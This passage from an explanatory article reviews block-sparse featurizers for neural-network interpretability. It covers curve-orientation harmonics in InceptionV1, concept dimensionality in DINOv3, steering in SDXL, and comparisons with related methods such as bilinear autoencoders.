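If the directions within a block are at right angles and have length 1, the code alone is enough to compare two positions in the block. In the idealised week, Sunday is at (1, 0), Wednesday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Thursday at (−0.90, −0.43). The dot product is 0.62 for Wednesday and Thursday and −0.90 for Wednesday and Sunday, the same values as on the circle. As with capture, all seven days activate the same unit, and only the values show which days are close.

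An L1 penalty discourages representing the days of the week as points on a circle, because it favours a separate latent for each day. If the penalty is instead λ times the length of the block's activation vector, it equals λ everywhere on the unit circle, and separate latents would not reduce it. Under block-wise TopK, a day uses one of the K active blocks wherever it lies on the circle.

Fel and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind from a simple model of activations. Each concept is present with probability π, and its position is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball within the concept's own flat subspace. The activation is the sum of these positions plus noise with variance σ². For a known dictionary, the most probable code minimises

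½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log[(1 − π)/π × volume of the ball]

The penalty depends on how many concepts are present, not on where the activation lies within each. This shows that blocks suit activations with this structure, but not that real networks' activations have it. The model also gives every concept the same number of dimensions.

### Signed values and three variants

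A ReLU would undo much of the benefit. Suppose a block has the directions "right" and "up", and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Monday stays at (0.62, 0.78), but Wednesday becomes (0, 0.43) and Thursday becomes (0, 0), as if no day were present. With signed values, the same two latents can represent any point in the plane.

Fel and colleagues tried three ways of producing the code:

| Variant | Encoder and decoder | How blocks become inactive |
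|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Learned separately | Only the K longest blocks stay. |
| Grassmannian | The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned scale. Directions within a block are at right angles. | Only the K longest blocks stay. |
| Group lasso | Learned separately | Every block's length shrinks by a learned threshold, and blocks shorter than the threshold become zero. The loss penalises the sum of the lengths. |

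With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, the group lasso variant shortens a block of length 2 to 1.5 without changing its direction and removes a block of length 0.4.

The length of a block shows how strongly the concept is present, like the value of an ordinary latent. The individual values in a block have no fixed meaning, because rotating the block's directions and values together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To read positions, the researchers therefore compute each active block's contribution to the reconstruction and find the axes along which the contributions vary most. Distances between contributions do not depend on the rotation. The two sets of four orthogonal latents that failed to match across seeds would count as the same block here. But Fel and colleagues did not test whether blocks reappear when training starts from another seed.

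### One block for curves at every angle

Researchers had already studied one continuous visual concept in detail, the orientation of curves in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. As Fel and colleagues recount, Cammarata and co-workers in 2020 described a group of neurons that each respond to curves in a limited range of orientations. In 2024, Gorton found SAE latents that covered most of the orientations between those ranges, but each latent still responded to only a limited range.

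Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 on the same network and tested it on artificial curves rotated through 360 degrees. A single block stayed active at every orientation. Its contribution moved along a closed path, which they split into harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn of the curve. The second completes two, so it has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

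| Harmonic | Share of variance in the block | Share in the network's raw response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| Second | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| Third | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| Fourth | 7.2% | 7.4% |

These shares determine how similarity falls off with angle. If every harmonic traces an even circle, the cosine between two contributions, after subtracting their average, is

similarity = p₁ cos Δ + p₂ cos 2Δ + p₃ cos 3Δ + p₄ cos 4Δ

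Here Δ is the angle between the two curves and p₁ to p₄ are the shares, rescaled to add up to 1.

| Angle between curves | First harmonic only | Block | Raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.47 | −0.29 |

The block therefore represents graded similarity between orientations, while single neurons and latents each show only part of it. The higher harmonics make curves whose orientations differ by 30 degrees easier to distinguish than they would be on a plain circle. The block gives the second and third harmonics less weight than the network does, so nearby curves are somewhat more similar in the block than in the network.

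Any closed path can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding some is not surprising in itself. As a check, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced everything else with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for 0.04 per cent of the variance. The original harmonics are therefore a property of the network's response, not of the block or the method.

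The second harmonic may explain the older observation that some curve neurons respond to both a curve and its 180-degree rotation. Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second harmonic. This fits the observed responses, but they did not alter the block's position to see whether the responses changed.

### Sums of shapes with a known answer

With artificial activations, researchers can check a block against the true shape. Fel and colleagues made 128 shapes, half of them line segments and half curved, such as circles, spheres and helices. They placed the shapes at random in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them, without noise. The shapes need about 237 dimensions in total, so they could not all fit at right angles to each other. This makes the test harder than Bhalla and colleagues' version, where the shapes could all fit at right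 angles.

The researchers matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured the fraction of the shape's variance that the block reconstructed. This fraction averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three variants, compared with 0.99 for a method given the true subspaces. A TopK SAE averaged 0.53, even though the researchers counted as many of its best-fitting latents for each shape as the shape has dimensions. This SAE was the vanilla variant with a block size of 1, so its latents could be negative too. The gap therefore comes from grouping latents rather than from dropping the ReLU.

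However, the data followed the same assumptions as the method. The vanilla model used blocks of four latents, which was enough for every shape, and activated exactly four blocks, which matched the number of shapes in each sum. The researchers chose these settings from a sweep. In a trained network, nobody knows either number in advance, and both probably vary.

### Bits instead of reconstruction error

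On real activations, larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error cannot show which block size is right. Fel and colleagues used description length instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy:

bits = which blocks are active + their values + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

To set the accuracy, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, more and more coarsely. Performance at classifying images and marking the objects in them barely fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80 per cent of the original variance, while estimating depth needed about 90 per cent.

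Identifying which latents are active takes fewer bits when they are grouped into blocks. Picking out 64 active latents among 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same latents are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, picking out 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. The main comparison keeps the total number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the blocks grow. Identifying the active blocks therefore takes the same number of bits at every block size, so the gain has to come from a smaller remaining error rather than from this saving.

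Fel and colleagues trained 288 models on the final layer of DINOv3. At the 80 per cent standard, the Grassmannian variant needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four, and fewer than with single directions at every dictionary width and number of active blocks. The vanilla variant's best block size ranged from one to three. Where it was one, grouping saved no bits, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that structured codes beat single directions throughout. The researchers acknowledge that the minima are shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

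The best block size also fell as dictionaries grew. The paper suggests that a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks, so a block-sparse featurizer may still split a concept if its dictionary is wide enough.

### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

To find out how many dimensions concepts need, Fel and colleagues trained models with blocks of up to 16 latents and measured how much of each block was used. Their main measure was the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's code divided by its variance along the axis where it varies most. The stable rank is 1 if the code varies along only one axis and 16 if a block of 16 latents varies equally along every axis. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post on the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that the average stable rank across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3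 stayed between two and four, even when blocks had 16 latents.

The other 12 or more dimensions were not necessarily empty. In the curve block, each harmonic takes up two dimensions, so the widest axis has about 29 per cent of the variance and the stable rank is about 3.4. But the first three harmonics take up six dimensions and still leave out 11 per cent of the variance. Effective rank, which gives small axes more weight, was about 10 of 16 dimensions for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants on DINOv3, and fewer than three for the group lasso. The figure of "two to four dimensions" therefore depends on the measure and the variant.

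A block can also use spare dimensions without penalty, because TopK limits only the number of active blocks. It may fill them with separate features that often occur together, such as the colour and texture of one kind of object. A stable rank of 3 is therefore not enough to tell whether a block represents one three-dimensional concept or several separate features. Engels and colleagues' scores for irreducible features could distinguish the two cases if someone applied them to the blocks.

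### Cabbages, sunlight and object classes

Blocks in DINOv3 contain recognisable gradations. DINOv3 divides an image into patches, and the researchers coloured each patch by its position in a block. One block covers leafy cabbages and cauliflowers. When the researchers generated images to match points along a path through it, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. In another block, positions run from the foot of an arch to its top. These are different kinds of likeness, because cabbages and cauliflowers are similar vegetables, while the foot and top of an arch are parts of the same object. None of these experiments compares distances within a block with human similarity judgements.

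Lighting can be measured and ordered, so the researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They searched for blocks whose contributions varied with the light in the same way for every object. One block's length followed the amount of light at every height of the sun, and a second block tracked cast shadows. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents illumination separately from the object, but weaker evidence for blocks, since the value of a single ordinary latent could also follow the amount of light. The paper makes a more distinctive claim that position within the block orders lit regions by brightness, which it illustrates with coloured images.

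Blocks also detected object classes better than single latents. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers chose the block or latent that best identified it, and blocks had higher F1 scores at every number of active units. But the researchers also fitted a direction within each block to the class labels, which isn't possible with a single latent, so part of the advantage comes from the fitting.

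Maps of where a concept is active were also smoother than the SAE's. With 64 active units and blocks of four, they varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches. This would happen if one block stayed active across a rabbit's face while the position within the block changed from nose to eye.

### Steering within a block

Statistics on activations cannot show whether a model uses the positions. Fel and colleagues tested whether the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) does. They trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of size 16 on its activations and found a block for pretzels. They asked SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and, during four steps of image generation, held the block at a value it had taken on a real activation. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

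In a second experiment, they fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the cloud of positions in a block and generated one image for each grid point. They did this for hats, men and cups of coffee. Neighbouring points gave similar pictures, such as hats with similar brims and crowns. The grid's axes had no separate meaning, so no single direction controlled only the brim.

This is stronger evidence than the coloured maps because the researchers changed the position and the picture changed with it. It is also the experiment that bears most directly on graded similarity, since nearby positions in the block produced similar pictures. However, the paper shows this through example images and does not measure how distance in the block relates to differences between pictures. It also states that SAE directions cannot follow the curved cloud and that arbitrary directions could degrade the image,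 but it gives no measured comparison with either kind of direction.

### What other methods take as the unit

Several other methods replace single directions with something larger. They differ in what the unit is and in how units combine.

| Method | Unit | How units combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | A direction | Weighted sum |
| Block-sparse featurizer | A flat subspace | Sum of a position in each active subspace |
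| Mixture of factor analyzers | A region with a centre and a few directions of variation | Average, with weights that add up to 1 |
| SMixAE | A small group of signals with its own narrow bottleneck | Sum over the selected groups |
| Bilinear autoencoder | A quadratic function of the activation | Weighted sum of quadratic functions |

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit a mixture of factor analyzers to language-model activations. Each activation goes mainly to the region that explains it best, and its position along that region's own directions describes how it differs from the region's centre. The centres are points in the same space, so one can also measure the distance between two regions. Like Fel and colleagues, they use the same number of directions for every unit.

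Averaging works poorly when concepts add up. If one concept contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but every average, such as (0.5, 0.5), lies on the line between them. On the artificial shapes, this method reconstructed only 0.38 of a shape's variance. When Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but added the contributions, the score rose to 0.88. The regions were therefore usable, although the modified method no longer matches its own model of the data. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), which combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, also proves its main result for data points that each lie on one manifold, not for sums.

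SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, scored 0.71 on the same shapes. Fel and colleagues raised this to 0.85 by removing SMixAE's rectifier, a function that shrinks negative values, and selecting the longest groups for each activation. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much removing the rectifier contributed on its own.

Bilinear autoencoders go furthest from the usual design. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two weighted sums of the activation's entries. In the simplest case, both sums are the same, and the latent's value is (w · x)². Adding two such terms with directions at right angles gives

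(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

This is the squared length of the activation's projection onto a plane, so it measures the same thing as the length of a Grassmannian block. All seven days on a centred circle would produce the same value, so the code shows that a day is present but not which days are close. To see the order, one has to project the activation onto the plane, which the latent's weights specify. Dooms and Gauderis did this and found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Their method can find the subspace without data, but it needs activations to show the shape within it.

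*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Latents that combined several directions gave lower reconstruction error than latents with only one direction, and five dimensions captured most of the combined latents well. In one of them, the word "drug" lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol. When the researchers removed the limit on how many directions a latent could combine, most latents spread over many dimensions, so the low dimensionality came partly from the limit.

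Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Agreement between individual latents was 15 to 50 per cent, while agreement between the subspaces covered by whole dictionaries was over 90 per cent for similar penalties. This supports treating subspaces as more reliable than latents, but combined latents varied too, so using larger units does not guarantee that the same ones reappear. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

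### Fixed sizes, one developer and separate blocks

The bilinear results from universities in Antwerp and Brussels independently suggest that multidimensional units are useful in language models, but they don't test block-sparse featurizers. The evidence for those comes from their developers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the method's success. The company has published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

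Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks would suit language or video without changes, because features there may be organised in hierarchies or over time. They also suggest that visual concepts have few dimensions because pictures show a three-dimensional world. That limit does not apply to a concept such as "bird" in language, so a block size that works for images may not work there.

Researchers also have to choose the block size before training, and the same size applies to every concept. Most of the DINOv3 experiments used blocks of three. A block of that size could hold only the first harmonic and half of the second for InceptionV1's curves. The remaining variation would have to go into other blocks or stay in the reconstruction error. With blocks of 16, a concept that needs only one direction leaves 15 latents to fill with something else.

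Using blocks also leaves open how similarity between concepts in different blocks is represented. If robins, hawks and penguins all activate one "bird" block, their positions in it can express how alike they are. But if penguins have their own block, a penguin and a robin may again share no active unit, as they did after absorption. No term in the loss requires either arrangement, and in a wide dictionary separate blocks may well give a lower loss. Any remaining similarity would then lie in the angles between the two blocks' subspaces. Blocks of three units have three such angles between them, and crowding can affect all three.
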